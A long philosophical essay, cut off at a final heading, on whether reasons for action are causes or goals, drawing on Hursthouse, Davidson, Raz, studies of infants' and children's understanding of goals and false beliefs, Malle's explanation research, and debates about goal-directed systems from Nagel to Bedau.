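Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) describes behaviour that seems to have no further goal, good or bad. According to Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, Hursthouse defines an action as arational if the agent performs it intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion. Examples include shouting at objects in anger, jumping for joy, and tearing one's clothes in grief. Scarantino and Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* mentions gouging out the eyes in a picture of someone one hates.

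Hursthouse used these examples to argue against the causal theory. Davidson requires a desire and a suitable belief. The woman with the picture wants to gouge out the eyes, but she doesn't believe that this will hurt the person she hates. A causalist might say that she wants to express her hatred and believes that this will express it, but people in a rage seldom think about how to express it. He might also say that she simply wants to gouge out the eyes and believes that moving the scissors in a certain way will do so. This satisfies Davidson's definition but leaves out her hatred, which we would mention if asked why she did it. Scarantino and Nielsen conclude that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. They think that some of these actions are means to an end after all, while others resemble the displacement behaviour of animals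 whose motives are blocked or in conflict.

The examples are just as awkward for teleologists. The woman moves the scissors in order to gouge out the eyes, but she doesn't gouge them out in order to achieve anything else. It seems wrong to say that people generally do such things for relief. Someone occasionally kicks a car to let off steam, but most people who kick their cars are not trying to improve their mood.

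Salomone-Sehr (2024) argues in *Emotions and (Allegedly) Arational Actions* that many of these actions are rational. This is plausible for grief. A widow who tears her clothes may feel that nothing less would do justice to her loss, so that the act has value for her in itself. People can value an action even when they expect it to achieve nothing. Raz describes a miner who votes against closing his pit and says that he has "No hope. Just principles." *Beyond Rationalism* similarly describes someone who resigns from a job she got unfairly, though she expects only bad consequences. Her end is integrity, which is not a state of affairs that her resignation brings about. Sehon's rule of looking for the most valuable *state of affairs* would need rewording to cover her. Even so, the woman with the scissors need not think that she is doing justice to anything.

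Raz treats emotional outbursts as exceptions to his thesis about action. He thinks they involve some loss of control and are therefore less than fully intentional, like the actions of Rachel, a kleptomaniac who walks out of a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins. He also exempts idle movements such as running a hand through one's hair, and says that we should not seek a thesis about action that has no exceptions. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* likewise describes it as plausible that people do some things intentionally but not for a reason. If so, the usual definition of an intentional action as something an agent does for a reason is a little too narrow.

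This is a sensible way to treat idle movements, but it doesn't fit every outburst. Someone who fetches scissors, looks through an album for the right photograph and cuts neatly round the eyes has not obviously lost control. Exceptions are also a bigger problem for the value-based theory than for Raz. He wants to say what intentional action is in its full form, whereas Löhrer wants to use the value of a goal to explain why a particular person acted.

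### Do values make people too rational?

Capraru objects that if the reason for an action is whichever one makes the most sense of it, then everyone always acts for the best of reasons. We could no longer say that people who procrastinate or drink too much act on short-sighted reasons despite better ones. He calls this result Panglossian, after Voltaire's caricature of Leibniz in *Candide*, a philosopher who believes that everything is for the best. His targets are Tanney and D'Oro, but the objection seems to apply to Löhrer as well.

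As it stands, the objection confuses the best reason *for* an action with the best reason the agent has. A man's third whisky may make most sense as a way to numb himself for the evening. That could be the best reason for drinking it and still be much worse than his reasons for stopping. Neither D'Oro nor Löhrer has to say he was right to drink it.

Löhrer does make the objection easier to make. He says his method lets us distinguish rational, goal-directed behaviour from irrational behaviour and from behaviour that isn't action at all. But the man drinks to numb himself, so his behaviour is both irrational and goal-directed. A teleologist must allow for this combination, and Sehon's weaker principle does.

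Capraru's objection is stronger when one action serves both a good goal and a shabby one. Suppose a man visits his sick aunt every week. He sincerely values kindness above money, and his visits are kind, but he goes only because he hopes to inherit her house. Kindness is the most valuable goal the visits could serve, even by his own standards, so Sehon's rule wrongly implies that he goes out of kindness.

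Löhrer could answer that the nephew would stop visiting if his aunt changed her will. That would show what he is after, but only by overruling the ranking of his goals by value. Another answer is that the nephew values money more than he admits, just as Huckleberry Finn cares about Jim more than his stated principles allow. This is often true of people like him, but if we treated whatever goal someone pursued as proof of what he valued most, the rule could never be wrong and could never help us find out his goal. The best defence is to require only that a goal make some sense from the agent's point of view, rather than the most sense. That rules out becoming Pope as the purpose of the visits, and we can then use counterfactuals to choose between kindness and the house.

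### What a bare urge explains

A causalist can avoid most of these difficulties by denying that a desire has to present its object as good. On the Humean theory of motivation, a desire and a belief explain an action if they cause it in the right way, whether or not the agent thinks the action is good. The man drinks the paint because he has an urge to, and the nephew visits his aunt because his wish for the house moves him. Davidson defended his causal theory against the problem of weakness of will by pointing out that the causally strongest reason need not be the one the agent considers best. So the smoker's craving can be stronger than her wish to stay healthy even though she thinks it the worse reason.

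The causalist can also believe people who say they saw nothing good in what they did. In another of Raz's examples, Jamie hears a terrible accident outside his window. He knows that he can't help and that the sight will disgust him, and he could resist the urge to look, but he goes to look anyway. Afterwards he says there was nothing good about looking. Raz insists that Jamie did see some value in it, probably relief from the tension and a pleasure he doesn't want to acknowledge, and that he isn't being quite honest with himself. Raz may be right about Jamie, since people do get a furtive pleasure from such sights. But Raz would have to say something similar about every case of this kind, and the causalist wouldn't have to.

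The causalist lacks an account of why some desires make an action intelligible and others don't. If someone tells us that Rachel took the gherkins because she had an urge to take them, we learn what moved her but not what the point of taking them was. Davidson counts urges as pro attitudes, so on his definition her urge and her belief that she was taking the gherkins make up a primary reason. Yet he introduced primary reasons by saying that a reason must show us what about the action appealed to the agent, and Rachel's shows only that taking the gherkins appealed to her.

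A causalist can reply that explaining an action is different from making it look sensible, and that some actions have no point for us to see. This is probably right about Rachel, but it weakens the claim that giving someone's reason is a special kind of causal explanation, one that also rationalises what it explains. To keep that claim, the causalist could require that the object of a desire seem good to the agent in some respect. Setiya rejects this requirement, known as the guise of the good, but suggests that it promises to supply what the simple model of belief and desire lacks. The requirement is compatible with causalism, since a desire can cause an action whether or not its object seems good. But a causalist who adopts it will find the man with the can of paint as hard to explain as Löhrer does.

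## How children and adults explain what people do

Davidson presented the causal theory as common sense, and Sehon takes his examples from everyday talk. Both rely on claims about how people ordinarily explain actions, and psychologists have studied these explanations directly. Some think we mainly explain what people do by their goals and the facts of their situation, while others think we mainly attribute beliefs and desires to them.

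### Infants and the jumping circle

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants understand goals. In their animation, a small circle approached a large one, jumped over a rectangle between them, and touched the large circle. The experimenters repeated the animation until the infants lost interest, then took the rectangle away. The small circle now either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle.

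The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which they had never seen. If they had noticed only how the circle moved, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same result for nine-month-olds but not for six-month-olds. He also describes a control experiment in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so that even the first jumps were pointless. The effect then disappeared. Csibra concludes that by nine months infants treat touching the large circle as the goal and expect the small circle to reach it efficiently.

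By 12 months, infants can also infer a goal that they never see achieved. In another of Csibra's animations, a big ball chases a small one. The small ball passes between two barriers, but the gap is too narrow for the big ball, which has to go round. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it followed the small one through.

Infants also seem to consider efficiency when they copy other people. In Gergely, Bekkering and Király's *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2001), infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, and were given the lamp a week later. If the adult's hands had been free, 75% of the infants copied the head touch, but only 27% did so if she had been holding a blanket around her. The rest used their hands. The experiment had only 27 infants, but the difference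 makes sense if they understood that the woman used her head because her hands were full, and that they had no such reason to use theirs.

These experiments suggest that infants follow something like Sehon's first rule, which is to look for the goal that the behaviour best serves. They give less support to his second rule, about value, since touching a large circle has no obvious value. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing the second rule. The researchers showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths to reach its goals. The infants expected the agent to avoid unnecessary danger, and they worked out which goal it preferred from how much danger it would risk for each. So one-year-olds connect goals with their value to the agent. But the infants inferred that value from the behaviour, whereas Löhrer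 uses the value of possible goals to work out what the behaviour was aimed at.

Mascaro and Csibra (2022) extended the findings about efficiency to collaboration in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*. They showed 32 infants, aged 14 months, two agents working together. The infants looked longer when each agent acted efficiently on its own but the pair wasted effort. Infants do not seem to learn all this from their own actions. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), many experiments show that they understand the goals of actions they have never performed, such as reaching over a barrier for an object.

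It is less clear whether infants think that the circle *wants* anything. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". They think infants start with explanations like the first. To understand the animation, an infant has to relate the jump to the obstacle and to the place where the circle ends up, but doesn't have to assume that the circle has any view of them. The 1995 article had credited infants with the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely later preferred the term "teleological stance", which leaves out beliefs and desires.

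They admit that their evidence also fits the opposite view, on which infants attribute a desire to the circle and the first answer is shorthand for the second. Mele and Sehon disagree similarly about adults' use of "in order to". The animation of the jumping circle cannot show which view is right, because it includes no case where how things are differs from how the circle might take them to be.

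### Where Maxi will look for his chocolate

Psychologists separate the two by telling children about someone with a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test in 1983, and *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* describes the original story. Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it.

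From about the age of four, most children say he will look for the chocolate in the green cupboard, where he left it. Three-year-olds usually say he will go to the cupboard where it is now. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology and Evolution* cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies, in which preschoolers in various countries went from scoring below chance to scoring above it as they got older. Guesses would be right about half the time, so the younger children are not guessing.

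*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* sets out one common interpretation, that children who ignore Maxi's belief combine his desire for the chocolate with their own knowledge of where it is. Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think that these children are asking what Maxi has good reason to do. On their view, the children reason that it would be good for him to have his chocolate and that he can get it by going to the new cupboard, so he ought to go there. They then assume that he will do what he ought to do. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) call this "pure teleology". Unlike Csibra and Gergely, they think that a goal must be something worth having, at least in the minimal sense of being attractive or needed. Their account is therefore closer to Löhrer's, though it concerns how people understand actions and his concerns what makes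 explanations true.

The two interpretations of the three-year-olds' answers are hard to tell apart because finding the chocolate is both what Maxi wants and what would be good for him. *Theory of Mind in the Wild* notes that children asked to explain a character's search, rather than predict it, tend to mention desires. Perner and Roessler reply that a young child may understand "he wants it" to mean roughly "he needs it", which requires no idea of a state of mind.

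Perner and colleagues looked for evidence in competitive games, where the players' desires conflict. Three children threw dice to collect beads, and the first to fill her stack won. They could take beads from a common supply or from another player. If young children understand desires but not beliefs, they should see the point of taking a rival's beads. But if they think of goals as simply good, they should find it puzzling, because it can't be good both for a stack to be filled and for it not to be. Children who passed the false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed it.

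This result fits the prediction well, but it is a correlation. Children who pass the false-belief test may simply be better at planning, or less worried about upsetting a playmate.

There is also evidence that infants take account of beliefs long before they can pass the spoken test. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (2021) describes an online experiment in which infants saw rabbits open boxes, one of which held a toy that a character wanted. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, the infants spent about 58% of the time looking at the rabbit who opened the right box. When the rabbits wrongly believed that the toy was still in its old box, the infants spent 57% of the time looking at the rabbit who opened that one. These preferences were small, but the difference between the two conditions was large for a study of this kind. If infants do take the rabbits' beliefs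 into account, pure teleology can't be the only way young children understand actions, though it could still describe how three-year-olds arrive at their spoken answers.

### Reasons from another person's perspective

Pure teleology can't explain why Maxi goes to the green cupboard, since he has no good reason to go there. Csibra and Gergely think children solve such problems by extending their earlier way of explaining actions. On this view, children attribute an imaginary state of affairs to the person's mind and look for behaviour that would be reasonable if it were real. Mathematicians similarly introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. Csibra and Gergely think people seldom need to mention true beliefs, just as a mathematician doesn't usually treat 5 as a complex number with an imaginary part of zero.

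Perner and Roessler propose a similar account, "teleology-in-perspective". A four-year-old reasons that if the chocolate were still in the green cupboard, Maxi would have good reason to look there. She has to keep track of what Maxi has seen and reason about a situation that isn't real. She does not need to imagine being Maxi, or know a general law about how people with certain beliefs and desires behave.

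If this is how children understand false beliefs, they should make the same mistakes about beliefs as they do about what would have happened. Perner and colleagues report a test of this prediction in which a mother puts sweets on either a high or a low shelf. Her tall son can reach both shelves, but her small daughter can reach only the low one, and whoever finds the sweets takes them to their own room. In one story, the sweets are on the high shelf and the boy takes them. Experimenters asked seven- and eight-year-olds where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead. Most said they would be in her room, although she could not have reached them.

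In another version, the mother mistakes the boy for the girl because he is stooping. When asked where she *thinks* the sweets are, children tend to give the same wrong answer, the girl's room. Perner and colleagues point out that a child who simply imagined being the mother should get this right. This result is their most distinctive evidence, because rival accounts had not predicted it. But both questions require children to remember that the girl can't reach the high shelf, and forgetting this would produce the same wrong answer to each.

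Perner and Roessler also think that adults ordinarily explain actions in this way. In an example from Perner and Frank Esken, Bernhard the baker gets up at three in the morning because his bread has to be ready by seven. The explanation mentions no state of mind, and they think we need to mention one only in unusual cases. Their claim about adults does not follow from the evidence about children, because children might stop explaining actions this way as they grow up.

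### How often adults give the agent's reasons

In *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*, the philosopher Uwe Peters challenges the claim about adults. Its supporters point out that someone deciding whether to leave for a meeting at two o'clock looks at the clock and doesn't examine her own beliefs, and that if Maxi asked for advice, we would tell him where the chocolate really is. Peters replies that deciding what to do and giving advice are different from explaining what somebody else has done. He then turns to the social psychologist Bertram Malle, who has collected thousands of explanations that people gave in their own words.

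Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, used several methods. In one study, 139 students wrote down how they had explained something they or someone else did. In another, the researchers recorded pairs of people talking about upsetting or confusing events, and picked out the explanations that came up. Trained coders then classified each explanation. If it gave the agent's own reason, they recorded whether this was a belief or a desire, and whether the speaker used a verb such as "think" or "want". Malle and colleagues illustrate the four possibilities with a woman who goes to an Italian café:

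| | With a verb for the state of mind | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | because she wants an authentic cappuccino | to have an authentic cappuccino |
| Belief | because she thinks they have the best cappuccino | because they have the best cappuccino |

Malle distinguishes explanations that give the agent's reasons from those that give what lies behind the reasons, such as "She is lazy" for someone who didn't vote. Peters cites figures from five of Malle's studies, with over 700 participants and more than 6,000 explanations. People gave the agent's reasons in about 80% of explanations of their own actions and 60% of those of other people's. Since Malle defines reasons as the contents of beliefs and desires, Peters concludes that adults mostly explain actions by states of mind.

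But speakers left out the verb more often than they included it. Perner and Roessler could say that "because they have the best cappuccino" cites a fact about the café, and "to have an authentic cappuccino" cites a goal. Malle's coders counted both as reasons, so we can't tell from his figures which description is correct. Peters recognises this and relies largely on a further test.

### "But she didn't believe it"

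It is baffling to say that Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner, but that she didn't believe she was late. It is also baffling to say that a woman is running towards a train because that's the way to catch it, but that she doesn't believe it is. Peters infers that the first half of each sentence already attributes a belief to the woman, although it doesn't mention one.

The test shows that anyone who accepts the explanation must also accept that Jane had the belief, but not that the belief is part of what explains her call. If someone says that Jane drove home and then adds that there was no fuel in the car, we are baffled too, but "Jane drove home" isn't a statement about fuel. Alvarez and O'Brien observe in different ways that an explanation can depend on something we take for granted when we give it.

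Perner and colleagues also agree that a fact can't be Jane's reason unless she is aware of it. Peters anticipates that they might speak of her perspective instead of her beliefs, and answers that it is the word "believe" that makes the addition baffling. But "because she was late for dinner, but she had no idea that she was" is just as baffling. Any way of denying that Jane knew she was late seems to have this effect, so the test can't show that people think of her awareness specifically as a belief. The test does count against the idea that adults use *pure* teleology, which ignores what the agent is aware of, but Perner and colleagues think that adults have moved beyond it.

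### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Peters finds more evidence in differences between how people explain their own actions and how they explain other people's. Malle and colleagues combined nine studies, with over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, and found three such differences:

1. People gave more reasons for their own actions, and more often explained other people's by background factors such as personality or upbringing (*d* = 0.69).
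2. When they gave reasons, they cited more beliefs and fewer desires for themselves than for others (*d* = 0.40).
3. When they cited beliefs, they more often left out "I thought" for themselves than "she thought" for others (*d* = 0.45).

The number *d* gives the size of a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually regard 0.5 as medium.

Peters argues that if we explained everyone's actions by the same public facts, these differences shouldn't exist. This is a good objection to pure teleology, but people don't always know the public facts. Someone who sees a woman enter a café may not know that her friends are inside. He can still guess that she wants a drink, because most people who go to cafés do. Malle and colleagues explain the second difference in a similar way, noting that beliefs often depend on details an observer doesn't know.

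Peters therefore argues that if teleology-in-perspective were our preferred method, people would use it more, and so give more reasons, when explaining the actions of someone they know well. But in a study of 398 students, Malle and colleagues found that people were no more likely to give reasons for the actions of someone they knew well than for a stranger's. A follow-up, in which 56 students explained 506 actions by strangers, friends and relatives, gave the same result.

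Malle and colleagues noticed a weakness in both studies. Participants chose the actions themselves, so they may have picked actions by strangers that were easy to explain. In a further study, which Peters does not discuss, participants described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what that person had done. Strangers then listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. The two groups gave reasons about equally often, which supports Peters. But people who knew the agent cited more beliefs, an average of 0.98 per action against the strangers' 0.60, and fewer desires.

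One speaker explained why a woman had said she would stay two nights by mentioning the woman's plans with a friend on Saturday morning. The coders classified this as a belief, though the speaker had only stated a fact about the woman's weekend. Knowing someone well apparently helps people find the facts that person acted on, as Perner and Roessler would expect.

How many reasons people give depends on their willingness as well as their knowledge. In another study, Malle and colleagues asked some observers to make a stranger look good. These observers gave 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 for other observers and 1.79 for people explaining their own actions. So observers can often think of reasons for what a stranger did, but don't usually make the effort.

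### What these findings can decide

Perner and Roessler make a claim about which facts people think of and mention when they explain actions. Sehon and Löhrer ask what makes those explanations true, and they already assume that an interpreter needs a theory of what the agent believes. If Peters is right that adults constantly attribute beliefs, Sehon can say that they do so to find out what the behaviour was directed at. If Perner and Roessler are right about adults, Davidson can still say that beliefs and desires caused the actions, even though nobody mentioned them.

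Malle's counts also can't show whether people regard reasons as causes. According to Malle and colleagues, "because she wants an authentic cappuccino" and "to have an authentic cappuccino" express the same hypothesis in different words, and both sides in the philosophical dispute can accept this.

The research matters more for conceptual causalism, which is about our concept of acting for a reason. Csibra and Gergely believe that infants' first explanations are neither causal nor about the mind. If so, someone can understand that a thing happens for the sake of a goal without any idea of beliefs and desires that cause it. This would be evidence against treating "in order to" as short for a causal claim. The evidence would not be conclusive, because an infant's idea of a goal may be simpler than an adult's, and Csibra and Gergely think that older children do come to treat desires as causes.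 Even then, they say, we judge an explanation like "It wanted to be on the other side" by whether being there would make crossing the road reasonable, so on their account adults' explanations are both causal and teleological.

None of these experiments tests Löhrer's more specific claim that we identify an agent's goal by asking which goal would be most valuable. Malle's coders had a separate category for explanations that cite what the agent valued, but the researchers used it only to exclude these from their comparison of beliefs and desires. A direct test would describe an action that serves two goals, one of which the agent values more, and ask people why she did it. Experimenters could then add a detail that suggests she was pursuing the less valuable goal and see how readily people change their answer.

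## Whether a goal-directed system must serve some good

A woodpecker hunting for grubs, a missile following an aircraft and a pair of kidneys all seem to work towards something. The woodpecker may find grubs attractive, but missiles and kidneys find nothing attractive. If they have goals, a thing can have a goal without seeing any value in it. But perhaps a goal-directed system, living or built, must still do some good to someone or something. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued for this in 1992, against others who hoped to define goals purely in terms of causes.

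### Plasticity and persistence

Those philosophers drew on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1943 its founder, Norbert Wiener, and two colleagues proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). In negative feedback, the results of a system's behaviour return to it as a signal that limits what it does next. A thermostat turns on the heating, and the resulting warmth makes it turn the heating off. This requires no mind, and nothing in the future has to act on the present.

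Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, identified goal-directed systems by two features of their behaviour. The behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise stop it. Nagel's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Kidneys take water out of the blood and muscles release water into it. When a runner sweats or drinks, both rates change until the concentration is back to normal.

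In *Teleology*, Tugby sets out Nagel's definition more formally. Suppose a system is in state G, and whether it stays there depends on its parts A, B and C. Suppose also a change in A would take the system out of G if B and C stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if, when A changes, B and C change in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of changes than others, so on this account goal-directedness comes in degrees.

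### Marbles and pendulums

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl passes this test, because it rolls back to the bottom however often we push it away and from any side. A pendulum similarly comes to rest at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that nearly all processes that restore an equilibrium would pass, and looked for a further condition to exclude them.

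A system can have a goal even if nobody takes an interest in the state it returns to. There are surely living things that nobody has discovered, and they have goals. Nor is people's interest enough to give a system a goal, since someone can care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

Nagel suggested that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent, so that the value of one does not fix the value of another. Bedau first takes this to mean that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. Temperature and gravity both affect its swing, and neither determines the other. Most real pendulums are like this to some extent, but none of them aims at anything.

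Requiring a goal-directed system to have two independent *restoring* forces, as the blood has kidneys and muscles, would not exclude every pendulum. If we put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well would exclude Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to each other.

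Another proposal is that whatever disturbs the system must be independent of whatever restores it. In a system that works properly, though, each disturbance produces a matching correction, so the two are not independent. Nagel therefore allowed for a match due to the system's own structure. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by controlling the flow of steam. If we disconnect it, the position of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau replies that a bowl has a structure too, and if we smash the bowl, nothing brings the marble back after a push.

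The last proposal is that the connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

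These examples show that extra variables, forces and complications don't create a goal. But none of them works by negative feedback, and Tugby points out that requiring feedback would exclude marbles and pendulums. Bedau says only briefly that similar conclusions apply to feedback accounts. A star is a better counterexample to those accounts. If the nuclear reactions in its core speed up, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the reactions down. This is negative feedback, but few people would say that the star is trying to keep its temperature steady.

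### What the marble lacks

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. The woodpecker's hunting feeds the woodpecker, and the governor helps the people who use the engine.

He tests this by adding a benefit without changing how the marble moves. In one case, an animal's organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to measure how stable the surface is. The marble rolls as it did before, but the organ and the instrument have functions and belong to goal-directed systems, the animal and the people.

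One could object that the marble's place in a more complex system is what makes the difference. Bedau replies that a solar system full of planets, moons and comets can contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal, which shows that complexity isn't enough. But the animal presumably uses the marble's position to correct its posture, and nothing in the solar system does anything similar. To show that the benefit matters, and not just this use, Bedau would need an example of an animal that corrects its posture in the same way but doesn't benefit from it, and he doesn't give one.

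He explains what he means by benefit with three conditions. X is good for Y, roughly, if:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own;
2. what is good for Y does not depend on how much anyone else values Y; and
3. X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant doesn't want it. The whirlpool in a draining bathtub also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, because the whirlpool has no interests. Bedau is not talking about moral value. He also leaves open whether interests exist in nature or observers project them onto it. If observers project interests, he says, they may project goals too.

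Bedau does not explain why a plant has interests and a whirlpool doesn't. A natural answer, that the plant's parts work to keep it alive and growing, already describes the plant as goal-directed, and benefit was supposed to help explain goal-directedness. Bedau discusses this kind of circularity and thinks it may be harmless, since two concepts can help explain each other even if neither is more basic. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves us without a way to find out whether an unfamiliar system has goals. We would have to know whether anything was good for it, and to know that we might first have to know its goals.

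### Selection instead of benefit

Most philosophers of biology explain functions by natural selection rather than by benefit. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend the theory that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why we have them. The theory explains why a heart that can't pump is defective, since hearts were still selected for pumping.

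But even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Their goal is to keep the light around them steady, but the function of the movement is probably to avoid predators. So even if selection explains functions, it may not explain goals.

Bedau (1991) argued in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* that natural selection doesn't explain functions. He described a population of crystals that undergoes natural selection in a world without life. Selection would favour some features of the crystals, but nothing in that world would be *for* anything.

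A defender of Millikan's theory could answer that only the parts of living things have functions. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, accepts the crystals case but notes that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive. If they do, it is less obvious that their features all lack functions.

Nguyen's own objection is that something can have a function without any selection. Suppose biologists build a living cell from non-living molecules. It has no ancestors, but the part that takes in nutrients and fuels its growth seems to have the function of doing so. To test whether this function depends on the biologists' intentions, Nguyen imagines Alice, an expert who hits her head and comes to confuse this part with the one that stores the cell's information. She still knows how to arrange the molecules, and builds a perfect cell. Nobody intended the part to fuel the cell's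 growth, but that still seems to be its function. According to Nguyen, it has this function because fuelling growth is good for the cell.

This would not trouble Millikan much, because she treats "function" as a technical term of evolutionary theory and so does not have to capture its everyday meaning. Organisational accounts also offer an explanation of Alice's cell, without mentioning selection or benefit. On these accounts, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, as the part that fuels the cell does. But critics object that candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, so these accounts face much the same problem as Nagel's.

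### Goals without benefit

Okasha and Tugby both discuss goals without appealing to benefit. They agree that a system's behaviour is not enough to determine its goal, especially if the system never reaches it. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up, so nothing in the stream can be giving it feedback.

Okasha thinks the best hope for an objective account is an inner state that represents the goal. The system compares this state with its actual situation and changes the situation to match. This account covers the salmon and explains why human plans count as goal-directed. It is less clear that it covers a tadpole's development into a frog, since we would have to say that the tadpole's genes represent the adult frog.

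If the usual examples share no such inner state, Okasha would conclude that they don't form a natural kind. They might have in common only that they remind us of a mind pursuing an aim. Another explanation of Bedau's marble, then, may be that we see a purpose in the organ of balance but not in the bare marble because only the organ reminds us of things people design. In that case, our reactions would be poor evidence that goals require benefit.

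Tugby takes goals to be real features of the world and does not try to settle whether they involve value. He concludes that what a system would do is evidence of its goal, and that the goal itself often consists in a power of the system directed at some end. He discusses a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door, trying to get out. We can't define its having this goal as the fact that it would leave if the door opened, because it might then feel the freezing air and decide to stay. Adding the condition that its goal doesn't change would make the definition circular. Tugby's view is close to Sehon's view of human action, on which counterfactuals help us to discover an agent's goal but do not make it her goal.

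Tugby also suggests that we might call the marble goal-directed, though much less so than a missile. Nagel worried that calling nearly everything goal-directed would make the term useless. But if goal-directedness comes in degrees, the term can still be useful, just as "heavy" is useful although everything on Earth has some weight. A difference of degree doesn't explain, however, why the marble in the organ of balance seems to have a purpose when the same marble in a kitchen bowl does not.

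### Harmful and useless goals

Bedau's view allows for many harmful goals, because he requires only that a system's behaviour be good for *something*. A bacterium that makes us ill is pursuing its own good. The behaviour also does not have to be best overall. Nguyen considers a man being tortured so badly that he would be better off dead. The man's heart still has the function of pumping blood, because staying alive is good for him in one respect even if it is bad for him on balance.

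Nguyen gives the same account of animals that breed once and then die. During mating, their bodies produce hormones at levels that help them reproduce but also kill them. Nguyen counts reproduction as a good for the animal. It is at least as natural to say that only the offspring benefit, and Millikan's theory can explain the hormones' function whether or not the parent benefits too.

Machines that go wrong are a harder test. Tugby reports an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a complex weapon pursues targets its designers never meant it to hit. Suppose it chases its owners' ships, changes course when they turn, and attacks again when it misses. This benefits nobody, and nobody thought it would. Yet anyone on board one of those ships would say the weapon was trying to sink it.

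Bedau can answer that the weapon is still *for* sinking enemy ships and is malfunctioning. He criticises Nagel's account because it implies that a faulty system has whatever goal it in fact pursues. He is right that we need to be able to call a system faulty, but we can do so by saying that the weapon's function is to sink enemy ships while its goal, as things have turned out, is to sink this ship. Okasha's plankton example shows that functions and goals can differ. Benefit is therefore more plausible as a condition on having a function than on having a goal.

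The case of a useless goal also suggests that a goal-directed system need not serve any good. Imagine a device with a camera and an arm that puts a pebble back in the middle of a table whenever the wind moves it. If someone built it for fun, Bedau can say that it does some good by amusing its builder. But suppose an identical device came together by chance on a lifeless planet. It would be strange to say that this device was *for* keeping the pebble in place, though less strange to say that it was trying to, at least if we say this of any machine.

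### Whether artefacts have a good of their own

A thermostat benefits the people in the room, not itself. For Bedau, this is enough to make it goal-directed, but its goal then depends on facts about people. If everyone moves out and the thermostat keeps the empty house at 20 degrees, it no longer benefits anyone. Bedau says in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. The empty house is therefore not a counterexample, but the thermostat's goal now depends on what someone once believed or intended, whereas Wiener and his colleagues wanted the goal to belong to the machine itself.

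We sometimes speak as if machines had a good of their own, for example when we say that old oil is bad for a car. And if a plant has interests because selection shaped its parts to do certain jobs, it is hard to see why a car doesn't, since engineers selected its parts for the jobs they do. People made the car for their own use, but that isn't a good enough reason to deny it interests, because people bred sheepdogs for their own use too, and a broken leg is still bad for a sheepdog.

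Bedau's second condition suggests a better reason. If an artist buys a car to exhibit as a rusting wreck, rust is no longer bad for it in any obvious sense. What counts as damage to the car depends on what somebody wants from it. But a gardener who wants a plant dead doesn't make drought good for the plant. By this test, ordinary artefacts have no good of their own, whereas Alice's cell does, even though she built it. Someone who thinks rust would be bad for cars even after human beings had died out will reject the test, but they would have to say what makes rust bad. The most obvious answer is that a rusty car is worse at carrying people.

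### Benefit and the value a person sees

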